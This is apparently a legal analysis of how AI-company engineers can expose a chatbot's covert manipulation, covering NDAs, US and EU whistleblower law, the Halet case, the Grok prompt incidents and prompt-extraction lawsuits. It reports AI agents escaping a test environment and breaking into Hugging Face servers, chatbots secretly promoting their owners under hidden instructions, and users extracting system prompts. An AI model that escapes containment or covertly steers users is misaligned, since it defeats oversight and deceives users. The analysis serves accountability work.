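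The disputed term restricts criticism, although some coverage calls it an NDA. Removing it would not free anyone to reveal confidential files. A DeepMind researcher released from it could say publicly that Google was handling a risk badly, but could still breach a duty of confidence by publishing a training record to prove it. British law protects some public-interest disclosures, including those made after a worker leaves, but Radar Digital notes that this protection has specific conditions and does not cover every public criticism.

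### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in the autumn of 2026. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) quotes a company statement of 1 October that said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A week later, the three published a letter disputing the company's account and defending their conduct.

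In July, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical point of contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. METR published its report in late August.

According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026), Korbak was told he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The letter said that Balesni, who worked with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

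Wang said that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. She said the company had given her the access for recruiting work and that its IT department never completed her request to remove it. The three also denied leaking to the news site *The Information* concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model.

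OpenAI says that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its information policies, but did not disclose the specific reasons. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

Without the underlying messages, outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Korbak says he received his explanation verbally, so there may be no document to confirm it. OpenAI has an obvious interest in denying retaliation, but it may also be limited in what it can publish about former employees, so the lack of a detailed explanation does not prove that the company had no good one.

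The case does not establish that giving information to an outside evaluator breaches an NDA. OpenAI had invited METR in, so some disclosure to METR was clearly authorised, and the reports describe dismissals rather than a lawsuit over a contract or trade secret. If Korbak's account is accurate, however, the case suggests that an employee can be at risk even when the recipient is authorised. The employee may also need permission for the particular document and how it is sent. An engineer who works with an evaluator would be safer getting that permission in writing, even if the evaluator works inside the company.

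Giving information to an evaluator whom the company has not invited is much riskier. The US immunity does not mention outside researchers, and *Callington* gives little reason to expect that a court would excuse an employee who breached a contract by disclosing to them. The three dismissed researchers warned in their letter that OpenAI might use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or restricting what outside auditors could see. If employees answer evaluators' questions less freely as a result, a company can face less scrutiny without changing its NDAs.

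### Proposals in Congress

Three proposals in Congress would create whistleblower protections specifically for AI employees. Senator Charles Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress reliably passes in some form. The Great American AI Act, a broader bipartisan draft on AI, also includes whistleblower provisions. None had become law when Sayidali and colleagues compared them in August 2026.

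The clearest common feature on contracts is a bar on pre-dispute arbitration clauses, which make employees agree in advance to take any later dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Arbitration can keep the evidence and the outcome out of public view, so the bar would help an engineer who wanted to challenge a dismissal openly. It would not by itself make an NDA unenforceable or permit anyone to disclose a trade secret.

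Grassley's bill could still weaken an NDA indirectly, because a company that sued an employee over a protected report would risk a claim that the lawsuit was retaliation. The bill would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the danger breaks no law. The defence bill amendment would extend protection to contractors, who often label training data and may be the first to notice that the preferred answers all favour one person.

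Wilson and colleagues recommend a more direct solution. They would make an NDA unenforceable to the extent that it forbids a protected disclosure, and let whistleblowers share possible trade secrets with oversight bodies without violating their employment contracts. Together, these measures would close the gap that section 1833(b) leaves. Wilson and colleagues would also protect reports to the government that a company had broken its public commitments. This protection suits covert manipulation well, since a company might have promised users a neutral model even if no law required neutrality. Wilson and colleagues are advocates, and two of them, Ganz and Koch, also wrote the later article with Sayidali, so the two publications are not independent endorsements of Grassley's bill.

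Existing state law probably offers the engineer less. California's advanced AI statute, SB 53, protects safety disclosures only if they concern catastrophic risks, which Sayidali and colleagues describe as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that praises its maker's chief executive is very unlikely to meet that threshold. More general whistleblower laws can help, but California's requires the engineer to identify an illegal act, while in New York a serious and specific danger to public health or safety is enough.

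### What the engineer's NDA can forbid

If the engineer in San Francisco copied only the system prompt and the 2,000 preference examples, the company's ability to enforce the NDA would depend largely on who received them.

| Recipient | Could the company enforce the NDA? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's lawyer | Probably not | A court is unlikely to let a contract block legal advice about suspected wrongdoing |
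| The SEC | No, for communications about a possible securities violation | Rule 21F-17 |
| Another US agency | Probably not, if the engineer suspects a violation it can investigate | The public policy defence |
| An evaluator working for the company | Not for disclosures the company authorised | Consent, which may cover only some files |
| An independent researcher | Probably | No rule clearly protects the disclosure |
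| A newspaper | Probably | *Callington* |

Before the engineer sends anything, their lawyer should read the NDA for exceptions. A clause permitting reports to "any government agency" would be more useful than Rule 21F-17, because it would not require a securities violation. A clause repeating the US immunity could help, as one did for Pircio. The lawyer should also check whether the engineer agreed to pay a fixed sum for any breach, since the company might then not have to prove its loss.

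The engineer may be asked to sign a second contract on leaving. Exit agreements often require departing employees to confirm, in exchange for severance pay or equity, that they have returned or destroyed all company files. An engineer who signs while a lawyer holds copies of the evidence has made a false statement, which the company could later use to attack their honesty. If the engineer refuses to sign, the company may guess that they kept copies.

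## European Union rules on revealing secrets and on obtaining them

An employee who copies evidence has a clearer legal position in the European Union than in the United States. Section 1833(b) of the US code lists who may receive a trade secret but leaves open whether an employee may copy one, and judges disagree about it. Two EU directives expressly protect people who obtain a secret to expose wrongdoing, although neither protects every way of obtaining it. Each member state must write a directive's rules into its own law, so an engineer in Paris or Berlin would mainly rely on French or German statutes.

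### The public-interest exception

The European Union's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive gives companies civil remedies against misappropriation, but Article 5 requires courts to dismiss a claim in four situations. Point (b), the most useful for whistleblowers, covers a person who acquired, used or disclosed a secret to reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" and acted to protect the general public interest. The other three concern freedom of expression and the press, workers' disclosures to their representatives, and legitimate interests that EU or national law recognises.

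| | US immunity | Article 5(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Acts covered | Disclosure, with use only in retaliation suits | Acquisition, use and disclosure |
| What the employee may expose | A suspected violation of law | Misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity |
| Permitted recipients | Officials, attorneys and courts | No list |
| Liability removed | Civil and criminal | Civil |

The companies' acquisition argument against Michael Pircio would have had little chance under Article 5(b), which treats obtaining a secret the same way as disclosing it. The exception also covers using a secret, so it could protect an engineer who ran a copied checkpoint to confirm that the model favoured the chief executive.

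"Misconduct" and "wrongdoing" presumably cover more than "illegal activity", since the legislators listed them separately. So an engineer who thinks it is wrong to make a chatbot secretly promote its maker's chief executive wouldn't have to identify a law against it. The engineer could also go to an outside researcher or a newspaper. The choice of recipient probably still matters as evidence of purpose, because someone who sends training data to a competitor will struggle to show they meant to protect the public.

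The American immunity is broader in that it also covers criminal liability. Article 5 blocks only the directive's civil remedies, and Dubey notes that the directive does not harmonise criminal law. An employee could therefore defeat the company's trade secret claim and still be prosecuted.

Recital 20 of the directive narrows the exception slightly, to disclosures that serve the public interest by revealing "directly relevant" misconduct. A company could therefore object to the disclosure of files that have little to do with the wrongdoing. The recital also lets judges excuse a person who had every reason to believe, in good faith, that they met the directive's criteria, which should help an engineer who misread an ambiguous instruction.

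The main criticism of the exception is that its test is vague and the whistleblower bears the risk. The directive defines neither "wrongdoing" nor "general public interest". Two judges could reasonably disagree about whether the public needs to know that a chatbot flatters a businessman, and the engineer has to decide what to copy before any judge rules. Because the exception is a defence to the company's claim, the engineer would normally also have to prove that they acted to protect the general public interest. A list of permitted recipients, as in the American statute, protects fewer people but is easier to follow.

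The European Commission had to evaluate the directive by 9 June 2026. Dubey's 2026 thesis describes the evaluation as still due, and the Commission does not appear to have published it since.

### Reporting a breach of EU law

The EU's Whistleblower Directive (*Directive (EU) 2019/1937*) gives stronger protection but covers fewer kinds of wrongdoing. A whistleblower's report must concern a breach of EU law in one of the areas the directive lists, such as consumer protection, product safety, privacy, public procurement or competition. A breach can be an unlawful act or one that defeats the purpose of the rules. Information about attempts to conceal a breach also counts, which fits an instruction that tells a model never to mention that instruction.

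Employees need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and that it falls within the directive. They need not show a public-spirited motive, so an engineer acting on a personal grudge is in a better position here than under Article 5(b).

Under Article 21(2) of the European Union directive, people who report properly do not breach any restriction on disclosure and incur no liability for the report, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe that disclosing the information was necessary to reveal the breach. Recital 91 withholds this protection from "superfluous information" that a person had no such grounds to reveal. The engineer could therefore report the 2,000 preference examples, but not the whole data store.

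Article 21(7) applies the same rule to trade secrets and lets the employee ask a court to dismiss the company's case. Under recital 97, the company must then prove that the employee did not meet the directive's conditions. This is nearly the reverse of how the American judge treated Timothy Loftus.

The directive also addresses contracts, where the US immunity has a gap. Article 24 prevents an employer from using an agreement or a condition of employment to waive or limit the employee's rights, so an NDA cannot forbid a protected report, even if it contains no exception for one. If the report falls outside the directive's scope, the employee can still rely on Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, though that article does not mention contract claims.

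An employee can report inside the company or go directly to the responsible national authority. Reports to EU institutions qualify for protection on the same terms. The authorities may use or disclose any trade secrets they receive only as far as proper follow-up requires.

The Whistleblower Directive does not list lawyers as recipients of a report, although they are the safest recipients in the United States. An engineer who shows a lawyer the system prompt before deciding whether to report would have to rely on national rules on legal advice or on the "legitimate interest" exception in the Trade Secrets Directive.

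The directive sets stricter conditions for going public. The employee usually has to report to an authority first and wait for appropriate action, for up to three months, or six in justified cases. There are two exceptions:

- the employee reasonably believes that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest
- the employee reasonably believes that an external report would bring a risk of retaliation or has little prospect of success, for instance because someone may conceal or destroy the evidence

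The example of destroyed evidence fits a system prompt well, but the engineer would also need a reason to think that an authority could not deal with the breach effectively. If the engineer has saved a copy and can send it to an authority right away, the risk of deletion is a weaker reason to go to a newspaper instead.

### Reports about the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and the companies that supply general-purpose models. Article 87 applies the Whistleblower Directive to people who report infringements of the Act. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* reports that when the Commission opened an encrypted tool for reporting such infringements, it warned that this protection would start only on 2 August 2026. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* adds that reports on product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information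 security could qualify for protection before then.

According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), the regulation amending the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the regulation postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The regulation did not change Article 87 or the general starting date of 2 August 2026, so the AI Act's link to the Whistleblower Directive is now in force.

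The engineer still has to reasonably suspect a breach of the Act, which is hard because the Act does not require chatbots to be impartial. Its closest prohibition covers deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions in a way likely to cause significant harm. Steering voters towards an executive's preferred candidate might meet that test, but giving flattering answers about the executive probably would not. The Act's transparency rules mostly require a chatbot to tell users that they are talking to an AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A chatbot could therefore comply while concealing whose interests it serves.

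The company might also have breached its duty to document the model if it described its post-training in a way that hid the 2,000 examples. But if the model was on the market before 2 August 2025, the company has until 2 August 2027 to meet this duty.

Consumer law is probably a safer basis for a report than the AI Act. If the company tells consumers that its chatbot gives neutral advice, the concealed line is evidence that it misled them. The Whistleblower Directive covers consumer protection independently of the AI Act. An engineer could mention both laws in the report, since the directive protects people who reasonably believe that their information falls within its scope.

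Reporting to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, also has a practical advantage. Under the rules in Osborne Clarke's text, the Commission can demand documents from a model's supplier and request access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to test the model. If a whistleblower gave officials the location of the two checkpoints and a copy of the concealed line, they could ask for the rest of the evidence.

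### When copying is a "self-standing criminal offence"

Article 21(3) of the Whistleblower Directive protects people from liability for acquiring the information they report, unless the acquisition was a "self-standing criminal offence". The directive does not define this phrase, but recital 92 lists conduct that the directive protects and conduct that it leaves to national criminal law.

An employee may copy documents they can lawfully open, or take them off the premises, even if their contract says the documents belong to the company. The protection also covers someone who opens a co-worker's emails, or files they do not normally use for work, where this raises only a civil, administrative or employment issue. It does not extend to crimes, and the recital gives hacking and physical trespass as examples. A hacker can be prosecuted for breaking in but keeps the separate protection for the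 disclosure under Article 21(7).

This works well for an engineer who opens all four items with an ordinary login. Exploiting a flaw in the permissions to reach a restricted checkpoint, or borrowing a colleague's password, looks much more like hacking. The cases in between, where the login works but national law treats the copying itself as a crime, are uncertain.

The LuxLeaks affair shows how this can happen. In October 2010 an auditor, called A.D. in the judgments, copied 45,000 pages of confidential documents the day before leaving the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg. He later gave them to a journalist, whose television programme exposed the favourable tax arrangements that PwC had obtained for multinational companies. Raphaël Halet, another PwC employee, saw the coverage and sent the same journalist 16 more documents in late 2012. The European Court of Human Rights sets out these facts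 in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023).

Halet's job gave him access to the directory where PwC stored some of the tax returns he took. The Luxembourg courts still convicted him of theft from his employer and of fraudulently accessing, or remaining in, a computer system. They held that the theft occurred when he attached the files to draft emails in an account whose password he shared with the journalist. At that point, the data had left PwC's control. Under the American ruling in Van Buren, his permitted access would probably have defeated the hacking charge.

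French courts have also punished people for remaining in a computer system after learning that they were not authorized to be there. The blogger Olivier Laurelli found a health agency's internal files through a search engine, because the agency had failed to protect them properly. He then discovered that the site was meant to require a login, and downloaded files anyway. In 2015 France's Court of Cassation upheld his conviction for remaining in the system and stealing the data. German law is narrower, because Section 202a of the Criminal Code requires the offender to overcome a protection against access, which an employee using their own login has not done.

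The better reading of "self-standing" is that it means something wrongful apart from the copying, such as breaking into a system. A company could argue instead that any crime under national law removes the directive's protection. But a member state could then defeat Article 21(3) by classifying every unauthorised copy as theft, and the recital's assurance about copying documents would mean very little. Even so, an engineer cannot be sure that a judge will accept the better reading, and a prosecutor may bring charges before anyone settles the question.

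The courts' treatment of A.D. supports the better reading. The Luxembourg appeal court accepted that he was a whistleblower when he gave the files to the journalist, but not when he copied them, because he did not yet intend to publish them. It gave him a suspended six-month sentence for the copying. In January 2018 Luxembourg's Court of Cassation rejected this distinction and held that the defence should in principle cover all the offences involved. Judge Calabrese used much the same reasoning in Pircio's case. An engineer who writes a note at the time of copying should therefore also record who will receive the files.

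### How Halet weighs harm against the public interest

Luxembourg fined Halet €1,000 for his part in the affair. He argued that the conviction violated Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, agreed by 12 votes to 5. It considers six things when a person claims protection as a whistleblower:

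- whether the person had another effective way to report
- how strong the public interest in the information is
- whether the information is authentic
- what harm the disclosure caused
- whether the person acted in good faith
- how severe the punishment was

Nobody disputed that the documents were authentic or that Halet acted in good faith. The Luxembourg appeal court ruled against him because it thought the documents revealed nothing essential or new after A.D.'s much larger leak, and that the harm to PwC outweighed their value. The European Court thought they were more valuable than that, because a public debate can continue for years and ordinary people can understand a famous company's tax return more easily than the complicated arrangements behind it.

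The court also changed how judges should measure harm. The appeal court had counted only the damage to PwC, and had not explained how serious it was. Judges must now consider every harmful effect of the disclosure, including effects on the public and on third parties. In Halet's case, the court considered the damage to PwC's clients, the breach of professional secrecy and the public interest in preventing theft. This change could easily hurt whistleblowers, because companies can cite more kinds of harm against them. Halet still won because the court thought the debate over multinational tax practices mattered more. There was also little evidence of lasting damage, since PwC grew after a difficult year.

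The same test would give very different results for the engineer's four items. Publishing a concealed line from a system prompt would embarrass the company, but embarrassment from exposed misconduct is a weak reason for secrecy. The internal messages might expose junior employees who followed orders, so the engineer should remove their names before publication. Releasing a checkpoint would give competitors and criminals a working copy of the model, which would count against the engineer.

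The Halet judgment also helps people who expose legal conduct. The tax arrangements were lawful and part of PwC's normal business, so the court accepted that Halet could go straight to the media without first complaining to his managers. The public interest in disclosure is strongest for unlawful acts, weaker for lawful but reprehensible ones, and weakest for information that merely contributes to a public controversy. A hidden loyalty would probably belong in the middle group if no law forbids it.

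Four of the dissenting judges objected that almost anything could count as information that sparks a debate, even a leader's health or a politician's bank balance. The objection has some merit, since an employee cannot easily predict what will become controversial. But it is weaker for covert manipulation, because the company has actively deceived its users, which is wrong whether or not the public is interested in the subject.

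The judgment came more than ten years after Halet sent the documents. By then he had lost his job and signed a settlement that let PwC register a €10 million mortgage over his assets. The court awarded him €15,000 in damages and €40,000 for costs. Halet is useful to an engineer as an argument to make to a French or German judge, because winning in Strasbourg would come too late to save the engineer's career.

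### Germany and France

Germany and France have both written the public-interest exception into their trade secret statutes, but with different tests. Section 5 of Germany's Trade Secrets Act of 2019 requires that acquiring, using or disclosing the secret be suitable for protecting the general public interest. Article L. 151-8 of the French Commercial Code requires the person to have acted in good faith and for the purpose of protecting the general interest. An engineer who acted out of revenge would therefore have a stronger defense under German law, as long as the disclosure could help the public, while French law would be more favorable to one who meant well but misjudged the disclosure's usefulness.

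France protects more kinds of whistleblowing than Germany does. Its general whistleblower law covers threats or harm to the general interest as well as breaches of law, provided that the person acts in good faith and without direct payment. Germany's Whistleblower Protection Act of 2023 mainly covers crimes, certain lesser offences and listed areas of regulation. An engineer who thinks that a model's hidden loyalty is harmful but legal has a reasonable claim to protection in France and a much weaker one in Germany. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body, visited five countries for its *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive*, and many of the people it consulted considered the scope of protection too narrow.

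French law also goes further than Article 21(3) of the directive in protecting whistleblowers who copy documents, because it can excuse what would otherwise be theft. Since 2022, Article 122-9 of the Penal Code has exempted whistleblowers from criminal liability for taking documents, or any other medium, containing information they learned lawfully, provided they then report or disclose it under the conditions of the whistleblower law. The exemption would not cover an engineer who learned of the manipulation by breaking into a mailbox.

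In 2004 the criminal chamber of France's Court of Cassation held that employees do not commit theft by taking documents they encountered through their work, if the documents are strictly necessary to defend themselves in a dispute with their employer. The test resembles the American rulings on self-help discovery. It would help an engineer fighting a dismissal, but not one who wanted to give documents to a newspaper.

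The Bundesarbeitsgericht, Germany's highest labour court, held in *2 AZR 51/25* (2025) that employees are protected only if they made a report or disclosure and it caused the employer's action against them. It is not enough that the employer acted because the employee knew about a breach. A labour court in Lower Saxony had already required employees to prove that they made a lawful report and later suffered a detriment, according to Loschelder's *Newsletter Arbeitsrecht* (2025).

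These rulings leave an employee exposed between copying files and reporting. If the company discovers the copies and dismisses the employee before he or she reports, the German Act may not help. The directive's immunity for acquiring information has a similar weakness, because it applies to "reporting persons", defined as people who report or publicly disclose information. An employee in Germany therefore has a strong reason to report on the same day as copying the files, or even to make an initial report first and send the files afterwards.

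### The engineer in Paris or Berlin

Suppose the engineer has opened everything with an ordinary login, and reasonably believes that the company is misleading consumers about the chatbot's neutrality.

| Item | Copying it and sending it to the authorities | Giving it to a newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Very likely protected | Protected if the engineer meets the conditions for going public |
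| 2,000 preference examples | Very likely protected | Protected on the same conditions, though a few examples may be enough |
| Internal messages | Probably protected if they concern the manipulation | Riskier, because they may contain personal information |
| Two checkpoints | Uncertain, because the authorities may be able to get them from the company | Very unlikely to be protected |

The first three items are small, directly relevant and hard to replace if deleted. In either city the engineer could copy them and send them to the AI Office or the national consumer authority that day. If the company then dismissed the engineer, it would have to prove justified grounds unrelated to the report.

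An engineer in Paris who copied the checkpoints would mainly have trouble showing that the copying was necessary. The engineer could argue that a checkpoint is a medium containing information learned lawfully, namely that the training had changed the model. But copying it is necessary only if the authorities could not get it another way, so the engineer would need some evidence that the company was about to delete the earlier checkpoint, such as a scheduled deletion date or a message ordering its removal. Without that evidence, it is safer to give the AI Office the file names and storage locations and ask it to demand both checkpoints immediately.

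## System prompts and recorded outputs as proof

The concealed line is the smallest piece of evidence the engineer has found and the easiest to understand. But a file containing it shows only that somebody wrote those words. The company could say the line was a draft, a test or a joke that never reached a customer.

To answer that, the engineer needs to show that the company's servers sent the line to the model in real conversations, for how long, and who put it there. Software companies generally keep a change log that lists the lines added or removed, the account that made each edit, the time, and often who approved it. A deployment log shows when a version went live and for which users. These logs may not show the full prompt the model received, because servers often assemble it from several files just before sending it. The best proof that the model received the line is a logged request,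 a record of the full text that the servers passed to the model in one conversation. A request from the engineer's own test conversation would prove this without exposing any customer's private messages.

### What recorded outputs can show

Models choose their words partly at random, so one saved answer that flatters the chief executive proves very little. A careful tester would ask 100 questions about the chief executive and the same 100 about comparable executives, and save every conversation in full with its date and model version. If 90 of the answers about the chief executive were favourable and only 50 of those about the others were, chance would be a very poor explanation for the difference.

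The test would prove favouritism but not its cause, which could be a hidden instruction, the 2,000 preference examples, or training data that happened to include a lot of admiring press coverage.

Testers can sometimes separate these causes by using the developer interface, where customers normally write their own system prompt. If the favouritism disappears there, the chatbot's prompt is the likelier source. But the AI company may add hidden text in the developer interface too. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) lists the prompts xAI had published by November 2025, including text that xAI inserts before customers' own messages to its Grok models.

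Manipulation with a rare trigger is even harder to catch. If it appears in one conversation in a million, someone who saved 10,000 ordinary conversations would have about a 1 per cent chance of recording it at least once, and would need about three million for a 95 per cent chance. A clean set of outputs is therefore weak evidence that a model is free of manipulation. Someone who knows the trigger can test for it directly, but that knowledge will usually come from inside the company.

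### The Grok incidents

In February 2025 an X user asked Grok who spread the most disinformation on the platform and told it to print all its instructions. According to eWeek, the list included an order to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that the instruction was real. He said that an employee who had come from OpenAI added it without asking anyone (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He also said that Musk had not been involved and that xAI removed the line once users pointed it out.

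Users found the prompt's wording themselves, which outsiders usually can't do. But a chatbot's account of its own prompt is unreliable because a model can generate plausible instructions that nobody gave it. Getting identical wording in several separate conversations makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Babuschkin's confirmation established that the wording was real.

All the information about who wrote the line and why came from xAI. Babuschkin's account is believable, since a company planning to censor criticism of its owner would have been foolish to let users read the instruction, but it also conveniently cleared Musk. The change log would have identified the account that made the edit, and the employee's messages might have shown whether anyone had asked for it.

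On 14 May 2025 Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt that told it to give a specific response on a political topic, according to IT-Online. The company said that whoever made the change had bypassed its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). xAI did not name the person, but it promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub and to stop employees from changing them without review.

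Outsiders could see the strange replies start and stop. Such a sudden change fits an edited prompt better than new training, which usually takes longer. But nobody outside xAI could check whether the editor had acted alone, or what else the edit affected. Soon afterwards, Grok expressed doubt about how many Jews the Nazis murdered. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) noted that xAI had not said whether the same edit was responsible. The company later said it was, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, but readers could not have worked that out by comparing the two sets of replies.

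Publishing the prompts made some later disputes easier to settle. In July 2025, users accused Grok of leaning to the right after xAI told it to assume that media viewpoints were biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). People could argue about that instruction because they knew what it was. When xAI tried to stop Grok 4 from looking up Musk's opinions that month, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) was able to link to the dated entry in the public change log that added a line telling Grok to rely on its own analysis.

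But the published history was incomplete. Also in July, xAI attributed a burst of antisemitic replies to several lines in Grok's prompt, including one describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison found that this text was not in any of the prompts xAI had published. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, so the omission may have been careless. But a company that wanted to hide an instruction could publish a clean prompt and run a different one. An insider with a copy of the deployed prompt could expose the difference in a few minutes.

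### Is a system prompt a trade secret?

Some system prompts probably qualify as trade secrets. A company may spend months testing instructions that make a medical chatbot cautious or a coding assistant thorough, and a rival could save that effort by copying them. It is harder to say whether a prompt is still secret once the company has published it or users have extracted it.

Publishing a prompt ends secrecy only for the text published, and companies differ considerably in how much they publish. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2025 that OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed nothing about the prompts of their most advanced systems. It also cites a report that one company's published prompt left out the descriptions of the model's tools.

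Prompts that users extract are harder to classify. *System Prompts Leaks*, a public collection, contains what it describes as the prompts of GPT-5.3 Instant, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.2. A company will struggle to call a prompt secret if anyone can obtain it by asking the chatbot. If users have to defeat a filter first, the company can argue that they used improper means and that the filter was a reasonable measure to protect the prompt. Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models* advises developers to block outputs that reveal prompts, partly because this would help prove that the company meant to keep the prompts secret.

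Users who extract a prompt may also break the company's terms of use. Whether this makes the extraction "improper" is an open question, according to Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*. The nearest precedent it discusses is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which the defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. The appeals court held that collection on that scale could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. One person asking a chatbot for its instructions is much closer to looking up a single quote.

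### OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical

A lawsuit filed in Massachusetts in February 2025 looked likely to resolve some of these questions. OpenEvidence, which runs a chatbot for doctors, accused its competitor Pathway Medical of trying to trick the chatbot into revealing its system prompt. The complaint quotes inputs that added a request for the "pr0mpt" to an ordinary question about an antibiotic. OpenEvidence sued for trade secret misappropriation, computer hacking and breach of its terms of use, among other things.

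Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) raised two main objections to the trade secret claim. The first was that OpenEvidence had called its prompt a "blueprint", a "brain" and a "crown jewel" without telling the court, even under seal, what in it deserved protection. The second was that a system prompt is not automatically a trade secret, since Anthropic and other companies publish theirs.

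Pathway also argued that it had never obtained the prompt. The dispute concerned a single 15-minute conversation in which, by Pathway's account, the chatbot kept replying that the question was outside its scope. Pathway said that an attempt to get the prompt was not misappropriation. This seems right on the wording of the civil definition, and it was probably the stronger objection, since even a judge who thought the prompt was a trade secret could have dismissed the claim on that ground.

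No judge ruled on either point. OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway suit in October 2025, after Doximity, another competitor it was suing over similar conduct, bought Pathway. The dismissal was without prejudice, and OpenEvidence said it would pursue the claims in the Doximity case, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). By then the Doximity case could not resolve the main question because, Steptoe reports, OpenEvidence had withdrawn its trade secret claims there in response to a motion to dismiss. It kept its contract claims, which survived a second motion.

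Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, reported on 20 October 2026 that the two companies had settled. A third suit, against Veracity Health, had already been settled. Gershenson and Pope (2026), in *Will AI Upend IP?*, write that the Pathway case "raised, but left unanswered" the main issues, and they remain open.

The litigation suggests that contract claims over prompts may hold up better than trade secret claims. Pathway argued that the terms of use did not bind visitors who had never clicked to accept them. The engineer signed an NDA, so that argument is not available to them.

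### What this means for the concealed line

The company's trade secret claim is weakest for the system prompt line that directs the manipulation, which has no obvious value to a competitor. Foley Hoag's *Litigating Trade Secret Claims Focused on Generative AI* describes *X.AI v. Bonta*, a March 2026 ruling on training data in which a federal judge in California was not persuaded by xAI's general statements about why AI companies need secrecy. xAI had not identified anything about its own datasets that set them apart from competitors' and deserved protection. A judge who took the same approach to a system prompt would want to know which instructions were valuable.

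A leaked or published prompt may not help the engineer, because it could be an older version or lack the line. But if the company has published a version without the line, it can claim that the line is secret only by admitting that the published prompt was incomplete, which few companies would want to do in open court.

The NDA may still apply to all of this. Many NDAs exclude information that has become public through no fault of the employee, so repeating a prompt the company has published should be safe. Confirming that an anonymous leak is genuine is riskier. The leaked text may be widely available online, but the employee's knowledge that the company used it is not public, and that confirmation may be what a journalist wants.

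### Change logs and internal messages

The change log and internal messages are usually the best evidence of intent. The company can hardly blame a confused employee if the log shows that an account belonging to the chief executive's office added the line, a manager approved it and it stayed live for eight months. An edit made at 3 a.m. with no reviewer would make it more believable that a rogue employee was responsible, and an honest whistleblower should want to know that before accusing anyone else.

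A log identifies an account, but not necessarily the person responsible. Several people may share the account, or one may have borrowed another's login. If an AI coding agent made the edit, the log may show only the agent, and the request that prompted the edit will be in a different record. Messages can help identify the person responsible. For example, "She wants the line in before the launch" connects an edit to a person and a motive, if someone can establish who "she" is.

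Messages like that probably aren't trade secrets. They are worth almost nothing to a rival, and the harm from revealing them would come from the misconduct they describe. But a long thread may also discuss training methods or unreleased products, and those parts could qualify. The engineer should copy enough surrounding conversation to show that the message is not a joke or a hypothetical, and leave out the rest. American courts generally let a party use an employee's statements about their own work as evidence against the employer, so the message may still be admitted if its author refuses to testify.

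The company may be able to keep some messages out of court under legal privilege, which protects confidential requests for legal advice and the advice itself. If a manager asked the company's lawyers whether the concealed line was legal, their exchange is probably privileged, however revealing it is. Privilege does not cover an ordinary work order just because a lawyer was copied on it, or a fact just because someone discussed it with a lawyer. It can also fail if the company sought the advice to commit a crime or fraud, but a judge has to decide whether it did.

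The US immunity does not remove this problem. An engineer who hands over privileged messages could damage a good case, because a judge may exclude the messages and even remove a lawyer who has read them. If the engineer finds a message to or from the legal department, the safest course is to stop reading, leave it where it is, and tell their own lawyer that it exists without describing its contents.

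### Copying the line for a lawyer

If the engineer in San Francisco copies the line for a lawyer, with proof of where it came from, five short records would make a fairly complete case.

| Record | What it adds | Main risk in copying it |
|---|---|---|
| The line, with a few lines either side | The exact instruction and its context | Neighbouring instructions may be trade secrets |
| The change log entry | The time, the account and any approval | It may include unrelated edits |
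| The deployment log entry | How long customers received that version | It may reveal details of the company's systems |
| A logged request from the engineer's own test | That the model received the line | It contains the whole prompt |
| The message ordering the line, if there is one | Who wanted it and why | It may be privileged |

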